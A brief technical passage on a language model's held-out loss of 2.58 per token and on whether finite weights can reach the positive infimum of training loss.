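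This model's loss on held-out text ended at 2.58 per token. The infimum of the training loss is positive for language models, so even if the weights ran off to infinity, the loss would approach a positive value. No published measurement shows whether finite weights attain the infimum.
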